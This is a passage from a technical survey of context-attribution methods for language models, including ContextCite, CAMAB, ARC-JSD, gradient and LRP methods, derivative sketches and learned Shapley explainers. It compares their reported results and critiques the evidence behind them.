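Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested single words as sources on the DROP questions. ContextCite still matched or beat the baselines, but its LDS values were lower than for sentences. They suggest that this is because more sources matter at the word level and words depend on each other more strongly. In one example, the model stated that the third quarter of a football game was scoreless. The word "scoreless" scored 14.1 in the sentence about the third quarter and 7.09 in the sentence about the first. The next highest scores were 1.54 for "Week", 1.5 for "After" and 1.14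 for "Falcons".

### Choosing ablations with a bandit

ContextCite draws all its ablations in advance, so half of them lack a given influential sentence even after its influence is obvious. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice of ablations as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. Their method, CAMAB, uses Linear Thompson Sampling. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a linear model and repeats four steps:

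1. Draw a random weight for every source from the distribution.
2. Keep the sources whose drawn weights are positive and remove the others.
3. Run the model and record the reward, which is the average log-probability of the original response's tokens.
4. Update the distribution with the new result.

The distribution starts with a mean of 0 for every source's weight, so the first ablation keeps or drops each source with equal probability, as in ContextCite. If a source then appears to support the response, most later draws of its weight are positive and the method nearly always keeps it. The method still randomly keeps or drops sources that have no apparent effect. The final scores are the means of the distribution, which equal the weights from a least-squares fit with a small penalty on squared weights.

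Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with KernelSHAP and ContextCite on the same three datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the top-k drop per response token on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Evaluations | Top 1, CAMAB | Top 1, SHAP | Top 3, CAMAB | Top 3, SHAP | Top 5, CAMAB | Top 5, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.617 | 0.362 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
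| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

CAMAB with 40 evaluations did slightly better than SHAP with 60, which fits the paper's claim of up to 30 percent fewer queries. At 100 evaluations, SHAP was ahead for the top 3 and top 5, probably because CAMAB searches for a set of sources that makes the response probable, and once it almost always keeps the helpful ones, it learns little more about how much each contributes.

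CAMAB's advantage over ContextCite was larger. At 40 evaluations, ContextCite's top-k drops on HotpotQA were 0.429, 0.591 and 0.632. Pan and colleagues also removed the top sources, generated a new response and measured its similarity to the original. By this measure, CAMAB with 20 evaluations beat ContextCite with 60 on all three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. But they ran ContextCite on their own server and the other methods through commercial interfaces, so differences in setup may have contributed. KernelSHAP also beat ContextCite on every top-k drop at 40 evaluations, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that ContextCite did better, especially with few ablations. Pan and colleagues also report 10,000 examples per dataset in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix.

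More importantly, the comparison omits LOO. An average HotpotQA context has 42 sentences, so LOO would give the best possible top-1 drop with 43 evaluations. CAMAB makes most sense when there are far more sources than evaluations one can run, or when the top 3 or 5 sources matter more than the top 1.

At 100 evaluations, CAMAB took 33.9 seconds per example and SHAP took 36.9, so CAMAB's updates add little time. But each of its ablations depends on the previous result, as in the Gaussian-process methods, while ContextCite can run all its ablations in parallel.

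### ARC-JSD

A LOO score uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the response. ARC-JSD, introduced by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also removes one sentence at a time, but compares the model's whole distribution over its vocabulary. If P is the distribution for a response token given the full context, Q the distribution after the removal, and M their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

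JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ_x P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)), summed over the vocabulary. A sentence's score is the sum of the JSD over the response's tokens, and the method takes d + 1 evaluations.

Suppose the model gives "two" and "four" a probability of 0.5 each, and removing a sentence changes this to 0.5 each for "two" and "six". If the response says "two", the leave-one-out (LOO) score is 0 because the probability of "two" has not changed, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0.5 bits. The JSD also cannot exceed 1 bit per token, so one token that becomes extremely improbable can't dominate the score. However, the JSD is never negative, so a sentence that made the response less probable gets a positive score just like one that supported it.

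The main accuracy comparison covers two Qwen2 and two Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It measures how often the top-scored sentence is correct. The averages over the four models are:

| Dataset | Average sentences | ARC-JSD evaluations | ARC-JSD accuracy | ContextCite accuracy, 256 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | about 6 | 80.6% | 74.9% |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | about 52 | 75.0% | 62.1% |
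| MuSiQue | 93.6 | about 95 | 70.2% | 56.9% |

MuSiQue consists of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The TyDi QA contexts here are far shorter than those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Five sentences have only 32 subsets, so 256 random ablations cover practically all of them. Sampling error therefore can't explain ContextCite's lower accuracy, and the gap must come from what the two methods measure. When a question needs two particular sentences, leave-one-out removes one while the other is still present, so it measures the full effect. In random ablations the other sentence is missing half the time, which makes the measured effect smaller.

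These results are good evidence for single removals when the aim is to find one decisive sentence, but weaker evidence for JSD, because the accuracy table doesn't include LOO with log-probabilities. However, Li and colleagues found that JSD balanced accuracy and computation better than several other distances between distributions. The scale of the scores is puzzling, because one example lists a JSD of 41.86 for the response "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", but the formula allows a score that high only for responses of at least 42 tokens.

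One proposal is to read uniformly low scores as a sign that the model answered from memory or that the retrieved passages are irrelevant. Duplicated evidence produces the same pattern, so it helps to run the model with all the sources removed before drawing either conclusion.

### Access to log-probabilities

LOO, ContextCite and CAMAB all need the log-probability of a fixed response after each ablation. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for newly generated text is not enough, because that text may differ from the original response. Pan and colleagues write that many commercial interfaces, such as OpenAI's and Together's, provide token log-probabilities, but that not all do.

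They also state that they ran ContextCite locally because it needs the full output distribution. This may be true of the published software, but the method needs only the response's total probability, from which the logit can be calculated. ARC-JSD does need the full distribution, which for Qwen2-7B has about 152,000 entries per response token. If an interface returns only the most probable tokens, a user can only approximate the JSD.

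None of these methods works as described if the interface returns only text. The user then has to compare newly generated responses, as TokenSHAP does.

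## Gradients, attention weights and derivative sketches

A user who runs the model on their own hardware can read its internal values. One backward pass gives the derivative of f with respect to every input token, so scoring 1,000 sources in a given text takes no more computation than scoring 10. Attention weights take even less, because the model computes them anyway. But neither directly measures how removing a source changes the output.

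### Why a slope can misjudge a deletion

A derivative describes a very small change, and a deletion is a large one. Suppose an attention head gives a passage a share p of its attention. Let w be the fraction of the passage removed, from 0 (kept) to 1 (deleted). Removing a fraction w multiplies the passage's weight by 1 − w, and the head then rescales all its weights to add up to 1, so the passage's share becomes

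p(1 − w) / (1 − pw)

The slope at w = 0 is −p(1 − p), while deletion lowers the share by the whole of p:

| Share of attention | Fall predicted by the slope | Actual fall after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The prediction is nearly right for the weakest passage but ten times too small for the dominant one. Ranking the passages by slope would put the middle one first and tie the other two.

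*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats this as a failure of agreement, meaning that the scores don't predict the effect of the intervention.

### Gradient norm, input times gradient and integrated gradients

Inside the model, a vector x_t called an embedding represents each token t. Write ∇_t f for the derivatives of f with respect to that vector. The gradient norm of source i is

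GradNorm_i = √( Σ_(t in i) ‖∇_t f‖² )

Liu and colleagues use this version as a baseline, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the absolute values of the derivatives. Both scores grow with the number of tokens, which favours long sentences. Neither score is signed, so a sentence that made the response less probable can score as highly as one that supported it. Both scores also reflect sensitivity to changes other than removal. If replacing "blue" with "green" would change the answer, "blue" may have a large gradient even if deleting it would not change the answer.

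Input times gradient restores the sign:

InputGrad_i = Σ_(t in i) x_t · ∇_t f

Gradient times input is the first-order estimate of how far f would fall if the source's embeddings shrank to zero. Like any slope, it can be inaccurate for large changes. It also estimates the effect of replacing the embeddings with zero vectors, which can differ from the effect of deleting the source.

Integrated gradients averages the slope over a path from a baseline x′, such as padding tokens, to the real input x:

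IG_i = Σ_(t in i) (x_t − x′_t) · (1/K) Σ_k ∇_t f(x′ + a_k(x − x′))

where a_1, …, a_K are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Averaging largely cures the error in the attention example. For the passage with a share of 0.9, sampling the slope at the midpoint of each step gives 0.30 with one step, 0.70 with four and 0.85 with ten. A user can check whether K is large enough by adding up the scores, which should equal f(x) − f(x′).

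However, the path removes all sources together, so even with unlimited steps the result generally differs from the leave-one-out (LOO) score. In the contract example, f is 0.6 · C + A · B. If this formula also holds when sentences are partly present, the slope for A equals the degree to which B is present, which averages 0.5 along the path. The method therefore scores A, B and C at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which are their Shapley values, while their LOO scores are 1, 1 and 0.6. With real embeddings, the scores don't match the Shapley values exactly, because half an embedding isn't half a sentence and may be unlike anything in the training data.

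Gradient norm and input times gradient take one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients takes K of each. The backward pass requires keeping intermediate results from every layer in memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so storing one vector of 16-bit numbers per token and layer takes 2.6 GB for an input of 10,000 tokens. A backward pass usually needs several such vectors. Integrated gradients needs no more memory than a single backward pass if its K backward passes run one after another.

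A backward pass can also take longer than FLOP counts suggest. The speed ratios that Cohen-Wang and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 imply that a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with rules for dividing credit. It starts with the model's output and passes it down through the layers, keeping the total constant. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and input i contributes x_i W_ij to that neuron, then

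R_i = Σ_j [x_i W_ij / Σ_k x_k W_kj] · R_j

For example, a neuron with relevance 8 whose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 passes 6 to the first and 2 to the second. Relevance passes through a nonlinear activation function unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule. In a purely linear model, each input's final score equals the effect of setting that input to zero.

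Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights A and the value vectors V. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance equally between them. The half that goes to the weights continues back through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores Z into weights that add up to 1:

R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_k R(A_k))

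In practice, a program multiplies the input by a gradient computed with altered rules, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes as R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f. The amount of computation is therefore similar to a single backward pass, as *AttnLRP* states. *AttnLRP* also reports more faithful scores than those from existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

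You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found two weaknesses. One is that dividing a product's score equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so f is 24. Computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, the inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. Computed as x₁(x₂x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers f by 24 in either order. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so consistency alone doesn't make a method accurate.

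The other weakness is the softmax rule, a linear approximation that can fail in the same way as the slopes in the table. To isolate its effect, You and colleagues tested CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors.

They compared these methods on BERT, using the short texts of SST and the longer film reviews of IMDB. The table also includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The correlations are with exact LOO scores, which they computed by masking one token at a time. The removal gap is the average output when they deleted tokens cumulatively starting with the lowest-scored, minus the average when they started with the highest-scored, so a larger gap is better.

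| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

None of these methods is a good substitute for LOO. CP-LRP came closest on SST. When only some layers used its rule, it helped most in the middle and later ones. But on IMDB, both LRP variants had about twice the removal gap of LOO. This is probably largely because reviewers often repeat their opinion in a long review, and LOO gives each repeated word a low score. An LRP score from two passes may be more useful than exact LOO to a user who wants to know which tokens together support a prediction.

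Integrated gradients did so badly on IMDB that removing its highest-scored tokens first did less damage than removing its lowest-scored ones. Its low correlation may come partly from the evaluation, because You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative. The study covers only one small encoder from 2018, so it is weak evidence about current generative models.

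### Averaged attention

A simpler method adds up the attention that the response pays to each source:

Attention_i = (1 / (M · |R|)) Σ_h Σ_(j in R) Σ_(t in i) A_h(j, t)

Here M is the number of heads across all layers, |R| is the number of response tokens, and A_h(j, t) is the weight that head h gives to context token t when the model generates response token j.

If the software saved the attention weights during generation, the method needs no further pass. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store them, so the user has to recompute the relevant ones from the hidden states. Storing all the weights would be impractical because Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its weights for 10,000 tokens would take about 205 GB at 16 bits each. The rows for a 100-token response take about 2 GB.

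How well the average works varies by model, without an obvious pattern:

| Model | Result for averaged attention |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Close to ContextCite |
| Phi-3-mini | Poor |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Poor |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Worse than LOO approximations with similar or less computation |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | About 10 points higher in mean average precision than on Llama 3.1 70B |

The last two rows are from Liu and colleagues. On Qwen, attention was the only baseline that their faster approximations to LOO didn't beat on both accuracy and computation. They call attention's result surprisingly good. Gradient norm had no such success on either model.

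One reason for the failures is that heads do different jobs. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances for the kicker, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Using learned weights for the heads instead of equal ones can correct this, but requires training.

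Attention weights also omit much of the computation, so a token with a large weight may have little effect because its value vector is small or because later layers cancel its contribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and changing the weights often left the output almost the same. In another study from that year, gradients predicted the effect of zeroing an attention weight better than the weight itself did.

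In more recent comparisons, neither gradients nor attention is better overall. *ICE* (2026) evaluated both on seven models in six languages. For the LFM2 model in French, the faithfulness score was 73.4 percent for gradients and 59.6 percent for attention. For Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7 percent compared with 80.4 percent for gradients. In every language, the results depended on how the test removed text.

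Test results also depend on how scores are turned into removals. Some tests remove part of each token's embedding, in an amount set by its score, so a method that gives high scores everywhere leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. Even after this correction, some methods found a small set of tokens that was enough to support the output, some found broader evidence, and others spread their scores over nearly all the tokens.

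### The backward-forward sketch

None of the methods described so far has a bound on its error. Liaw and colleagues provide one for LOO by adding higher derivatives to the gradient.

Their method needs a value function that is defined for partly removed sources. For each source i, let w_i run from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed). At a given position, every attention head in every layer then outputs

Σ_j c_j exp(a_j) u_j / Σ_j c_j exp(a_j)

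where a_j is the head's raw score for position j and u_j is the value vector there. The factor c_j is 1 − w_i for the tokens of source i, and 1 for text outside the sources. Setting w_i to 1 masks source i completely, as in an ordinary ablation by attention mask.

A Taylor expansion around the full input writes f as a sum of terms of increasing order:

f(w) = f(0) + Σ_i T_i w_i + Σ_(i,j) T_ij w_i w_j + Σ_(i,j,k) T_ijk w_i w_j w_k + …

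To delete source i alone, set w_i to 1 and all other entries to 0, which gives

LOO_i = −(T_i + T_ii + T_iii + …)

An ordinary backward pass computes every T_i exactly. The higher-order terms are harder to compute, because 100 sources have 10,000 second-order coefficients and 100 million fourth-order ones. Only the 100 coefficients whose indices are all the same matter at each order, but no known method computes them all exactly in a few passes.

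Random directions give estimates of them. Draw a random number g_j for each source, independently, with mean 0 and mean square 1. Differentiating the gradient computation in the direction g gives, after scaling, the sum Σ_j T_ij g_j for every source i at once. Multiplying this by g_i gives

T_ii g_i² + Σ_(j≠i) T_ij g_i g_j

On average, the first part equals T_ii and the rest is 0. For orders above two, the unwanted terms cancel only if the random numbers are complex, so the method uses complex ones throughout.

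The noise comes from interactions between sentences. In the contract example, with f again extended to partly present sentences, C doesn't interact with the other sentences, so any single direction gives its exact score. A and B do interact, so each direction gives their exact scores plus noise, which averages out over many directions.

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute f and its gradient on the full input.
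2. For each of m random directions, differentiate the gradient computation far enough to get the Taylor terms up to order N.
3. For each source and order, average the m estimates after discarding the most extreme ones. Use the same results to estimate how noisy the source's score is.
4. Run exact LOO for the K sources with the most noise, and add up the estimated terms for the others.

### The stability assumption and the bounds

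The guarantee requires the Taylor coefficients to shrink quickly. Let ‖T_r‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of order r. The relevant condition, called stability, is

‖T_r‖ ≤ α / 4^r for every order r

for some constant α. It limits the error from stopping at order N to α · 4^(−N) / 3. It also limits the total noise. The squared noise levels of all sources add up to at most α²/16, so at most 25 sources can have a noise level above α/20, whether the input has 100 sources or a million. This is why exact evaluation of a few sources is enough.

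The attention example shows how the condition can fail. Its coefficient of order r is (1 − p)p^r in absolute value, so no finite α works if the passage has more than a quarter of the head's attention. With a share of 0.9, the first four orders add up to 0.31, while the true effect is 0.9. The example covers a single head, not a whole model, but it suggests that the condition is more likely to fail for sources on which the response depends heavily.

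For a stable f, Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of calls needed to bring every error below a constant times ε · α, with probability 0.99, is of order

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or d, the number of sources, if that is smaller. The expression does not contain d. Differentiating f itself along random directions, without the backward pass, would take on the order of log(d)/ε² calls up to smaller factors.

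For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, multiplied by a constant that the theorem omits. With a failure probability of 0.01, the explicit settings in the proof come to about 111,000 sketches and 2,900 exact evaluations. If the input has fewer sources than this total, the algorithm runs exact LOO. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, but with them the proof is uninformative for a document of 100 sentences.

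The permitted error also scales with α, which is at least four times the length of the gradient vector. If that length is 5, the permitted error at ε = 0.01 is at least 0.2 in log-probability. If α increases for longer contexts, the permitted error does too.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, using functions with only second-order terms. The LOO scores of such a function are the diagonal entries of a matrix, and each call gives the product of that matrix with one or two chosen vectors. In the worst case, any method limited to such calls needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε of them, or d if that is smaller, to estimate the whole diagonal. A method that uses the model's internal structure in some other way could need fewer.

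### Why a sketch takes more computation than an evaluation

An ordinary evaluation computes one number at each step of the network, while a sketch of order N computes a polynomial with N complex coefficients at each step, forward and backward. The number of operations grows in proportion to N log N times the size of the network, and the working memory grows in proportion to N times the size of the network.

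For N = 4, one sketch takes roughly 16 times as many FLOPs as a forward pass, before counting the extra work in the attention step. This is because most multiplications in a transformer combine a fixed weight with a computed value. In a sketch, each weight multiplies four complex numbers, or eight real ones, and the backward pass doubles the work.

### The experiment with 12 passages

The only test so far used one prompt and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt contained 12 short passages and a question about what colour a coating turns when heated. Passage 7 had the answer and the others were irrelevant. The value function was the log-probability of the model's original answer.

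Liaw and colleagues ranked the passages by gradient, which put passage 7 first, and computed that passage's score exactly. They estimated the other 11 scores in 128 trials, using 8 sketches per trial and Taylor orders up to 4. The estimated sizes of the coefficients fell with each order, as stability would require, but passage 7 was always present. With the same number of sketches, estimates made with the backward pass varied less between trials than those made without it. For the four passages shown, the estimated noise was higher than the actual noise and rose with it.

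These results are better evidence that the method works mechanically than that it is useful. The sketches scored only passages that had nothing to do with the question, and four orders on one prompt can't establish that language models are stable in general. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and say that direct evaluation may be faster at this size. By the rough count above, 8 sketches take as many FLOPs as about 128 forward passes, while exact LOO for 12 passages takes 13 forward passes. If 8 sketches were also enough for 1,000 passages, they would take about an eighth of the FLOPs of exact LOO, but the experiment doesn't test that.

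## Explainers trained to predict attributions

Sampling, regression and derivative sketches all compute attributions from scratch for every text, although texts often have a lot in common. In restaurant reviews, for example, "delicious" and "rude" nearly always affect a sentiment classifier's output. A learned explainer uses such regularities. It is a second model, trained once on many examples, that predicts the attribution scores of a new text with few or no further evaluations of the original model.

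Training an explainer resembles an ordinary regression task, except that the accurate scores it should predict take too long to compute for many texts. Researchers can compute accurate scores for a limited number of texts, train the explainer directly on the model's outputs for ablated texts, or train it on rough estimates of the scores.

### Precomputed Shapley estimates

Yang and colleagues computed the scores. For each training text they ran permutation sampling with 25 permutations, the most stable setting on Yelp in their tests of random seeds. Their explainer is a BERT encoder, which turns each token into a vector e_i, followed by one linear layer:

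φ̂_i = W e_i + b

Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the sampled scores. The MNLI data are 9,815 ready-made explanations from the *Thermostat* collection, and the Yelp data are 25,000 explanations computed for the study. In each set, 80 percent of the texts (about 7,850 for MNLI and 20,000 for Yelp) were used for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

The table shows the Spearman correlation of several methods with the 25-permutation reference on the test texts.

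| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 permutations | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 permutations | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 permutations | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 25 permutations, different seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The explainer was about as accurate as 3 permutations on Yelp and 2 on MNLI. Judging by the running times for 25 permutations, these would take about 22 seconds per text on Yelp and 10 on MNLI, while the explainer took less than 50 milliseconds. At equal accuracy, it was therefore at least 400 times faster on Yelp and 200 times faster on MNLI. The 60-fold speedup the paper emphasizes comes from a comparison with 200-sample KernelSHAP, which was much less accurate on Yelp.

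Yang and colleagues write that the explainer is not as good as KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. Its rank correlation was lower only on MNLI, and on Yelp it was higher, 0.61 to 0.51. But when they masked the highest-scored 1 to 20 percent of tokens and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell, 2,000-sample KernelSHAP did better. Both results can be right, because the explainer's lead in rank correlation may lie mostly among the unimportant tokens, whose KernelSHAP scores are largely noise.

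The reference is noisy: two runs of it correlate at 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, but if the errors of the two runs are independent, the exact Shapley values would correlate with a single run at about the square root of these figures, which is 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI. Dividing the explainer's measured correlations by these square roots gives an estimated correlation with the exact values of roughly 0.67 on Yelp and 0.48 on MNLI.

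Yang and colleagues link the lower figure on MNLI to the smaller training set. The task is probably also harder to learn, because a word's importance in MNLI depends on the other sentence, whereas the same words carry sentiment across many reviews.

All of this concerns BERT classifiers in 2023. Yang reprinted the results in the 2026 dissertation without a newer comparison.

### Training on the KernelSHAP loss

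Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, had already shown how to do without precomputed scores. KernelSHAP finds the scores for one input by minimising a squared error over random ablations. FastSHAP puts the explainer's predictions φ̂_i(x) into the same formula and averages it over many inputs x:

loss = average over x and S of [f(S) − f(∅) − Σ_(i in S) φ̂_i(x)]²

Each training step goes as follows:

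1. Draw an input, and draw an ablation S from the Shapley kernel.
2. Predict the scores for the complete input.
3. Add the same amount to every score, so that they sum to f(N) − f(∅).
4. Run the explained model on the ablated input, compute the loss and adjust the explainer by gradient descent.

In the contract example, the exact Shapley values were 0.5 for sentence A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. Suppose the explainer predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1.6, so step 3 adds 0.1 to each and gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.09 to 0.06, even though the correction makes the scores for B and C wrong. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction always brings the scores as a whole closer to the Shapley values.

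If the ablation is "A alone", f is 0, and the loss pulls A's score from 0.3 towards 0, away from the exact value of 0.5. If the ablation is "B and C", f is 0.6, and the loss pulls the sum of B and C towards 0.6. Because the total is fixed at 1.6, this pulls A towards 1. The average of the two losses, [A² + (1 − A)²]/2, is lowest at A = 0.5. A single step can therefore move a score away from its exact value, but these errors cancel over many steps. With enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the loss is lowest when the explainer outputs the exact Shapley values for every input.

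This much noise makes training difficult, so Jethani and colleagues reduce it by processing several inputs at a time, drawing several ablations for each input, and pairing every ablation with its complement.

The FastSHAP paper tests the method on tables and images but not on text. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per example to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The best sampling method, a variant of permutation sampling, needed 200 to 500.

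The only result for text here comes from Yang and colleagues, who used FastSHAP as a baseline. Its correlations were only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI after three days of training on an A100. The explainer and the classifier had to share one GPU's memory, so each training step could fit only one text with 32 ablations. Yang and colleagues argue that this amounts to imitating KernelSHAP with 32 samples, which gives unreliable scores.

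That argument seems mistaken. FastSHAP never fits the 32 ablations of a text separately from those of other texts, and Jethani and colleagues used only 32 to 64 per example on tabular data. A likelier cause of the two low correlations is the batch size of one text, which makes the gradient very noisy. Yang and colleagues report that the optimisation was unstable, and they could have accumulated gradients over many texts before each update without using more memory. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence against FastSHAP for text.

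### Why noisy targets can average out

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, go back to plain regression on sampled scores, but with very rough ones. Let a be the true score of a token, t the noisy estimate used as its target, and p the explainer's prediction. Write p − t as (p − a) − (t − a) and take the average of the square over the random sampling:

E(p − t)² = (p − a)² − 2(p − a) · E(t − a) + E(t − a)²

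If the estimate is unbiased, E(t − a) is 0 and the middle term vanishes. What remains is

E(p − t)² = (p − a)² + variance of t

The variance does not depend on p, so the prediction that minimises the loss is the true score a, however noisy the targets are.

In the phrase "not bad film" from the section on sampling, the six orders give "not" credits of −0.1 twice, 0.7 twice, 0.6 once and −0.2 once. No single order gives the exact value of 0.267, and two of the four possible credits differ from it by more than 0.4. But an explainer that meets the phrase many times, each time with the credit from one random order as its target, minimizes its squared error by predicting the mean of the six credits, which is the exact value.

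Real texts seldom repeat word for word, so the network has to average noisy targets across similar texts, which may not work in practice. A large network trained for too long on a small dataset can memorise each noisy target instead of averaging over them. If a word occurs in only a few texts, the network also has few targets to average for it.

Bias in the targets doesn't cancel, so if they are too high by b on average, the best prediction is a + b, where a is the exact attribution. Permutation sampling is unbiased even with a single permutation, which makes it a good source of targets that take little compute. KernelSHAP's bias is usually small, but it could be large with fewer ablations than tokens. Covert and colleagues also tried SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, and the explainer trained on it performed poorly, as expected.

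Noisier targets slow training, so they require more steps or more examples. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps and grows with the variance of the targets.

The main test used an image classifier, with each image split into 196 patches and KernelSHAP runs of a million samples as the reference. Even when the explainers were trained on targets from only 512 samples, their predictions were much more accurate than the targets. The explainers were as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although their targets used about a tenth as many. Another comparison equalized computation by giving each image either 2,440 KernelSHAP samples or 2,257 samples plus its share of the explainer's training. The explainer had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP was about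 as accurate as the explainer for the same computation. Banzhaf values and LIME scores improved less, because their scale varied a lot between images.

The comparison also shows that an explainer can be useful even when there are no new texts to score. Someone with a fixed collection can compute rough scores for each text, train an explainer on them, and then replace those scores with the explainer's predictions.

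If this works for text, using one permutation per text instead of 25 would have cut the time to compute the 2023 explainer's 20,000 Yelp references from about 1,020 GPU-hours to 41. The same 1,020 hours could have covered 500,000 reviews with one permutation each. Covert and colleagues ran no experiments on text, and they leave open how best to divide computation between producing more targets and making each one more accurate.

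The 2023 results for Yelp also look inconsistent with the formula. Both runs of the reference add noise to the squared error between them, so an explainer compared with one run should have at least half that error. On MNLI, Yang and colleagues report an error of 0.0190 between runs and 0.0096 for the explainer, just above the minimum of 0.0095. On Yelp, they report 0.00664 between runs and 0.00000446 for the explainer, about 1/700 of the minimum. The two Yelp figures probably use different scales or average over different positions, so they shouldn't be compared. The rank correlations don't depend on the scale of the scores.

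### Starting permutation sampling from a prediction

A prediction need not be the last word on a text. Yang and colleagues also use it as the starting point for permutation sampling. They begin with the predicted scores, add the credits from m random orders, and divide the total by m:

| Permutations | Yelp, from zero | Yelp, from prediction | MNLI, from zero | MNLI, from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
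| 0 | none | 0.61 | none | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On Yelp, the prediction helped most with 2 permutations and very little with 5. On MNLI, it added 0.06 with 2 or 3 permutations and 0.02 with 5. This is expected, since the prediction's fixed error matters less as real measurements accumulate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added permutations help particularly with rare words, which the explainer seldom saw in training.

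The formula has a small error. It divides the total by m, but it should divide by m + 1 because the prediction counts as one extra permutation. Dividing by m makes the scores too large, so they no longer add up to f(N) − f(∅). With 2 permutations, they are about 50% too large if the prediction is roughly right. The error doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect the correlations in the table.

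A weight of one permutation for the prediction also looks too low, at least on Yelp, where the prediction was about as accurate as 3 permutations. If the prediction's errors are unrelated to the sampling errors, the best weight would be about 3. Adding 2 permutations should then be about as accurate as running 5 from zero, or 0.69 instead of 0.64. This is a rough calculation, and the paper tests no other weights.

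### AT2: one coefficient per attention head

An explainer that outputs one score per token for a known class does not carry over directly to a language model. Its response can be any text, and the scores depend on the response. AT2, the 2025 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets around this by reading the attention weights that the model itself computes while producing the response. Where averaged attention counts every head equally, AT2 learns how much each head should count:

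score_i = Σ_h θ_h · Attention_h(i)

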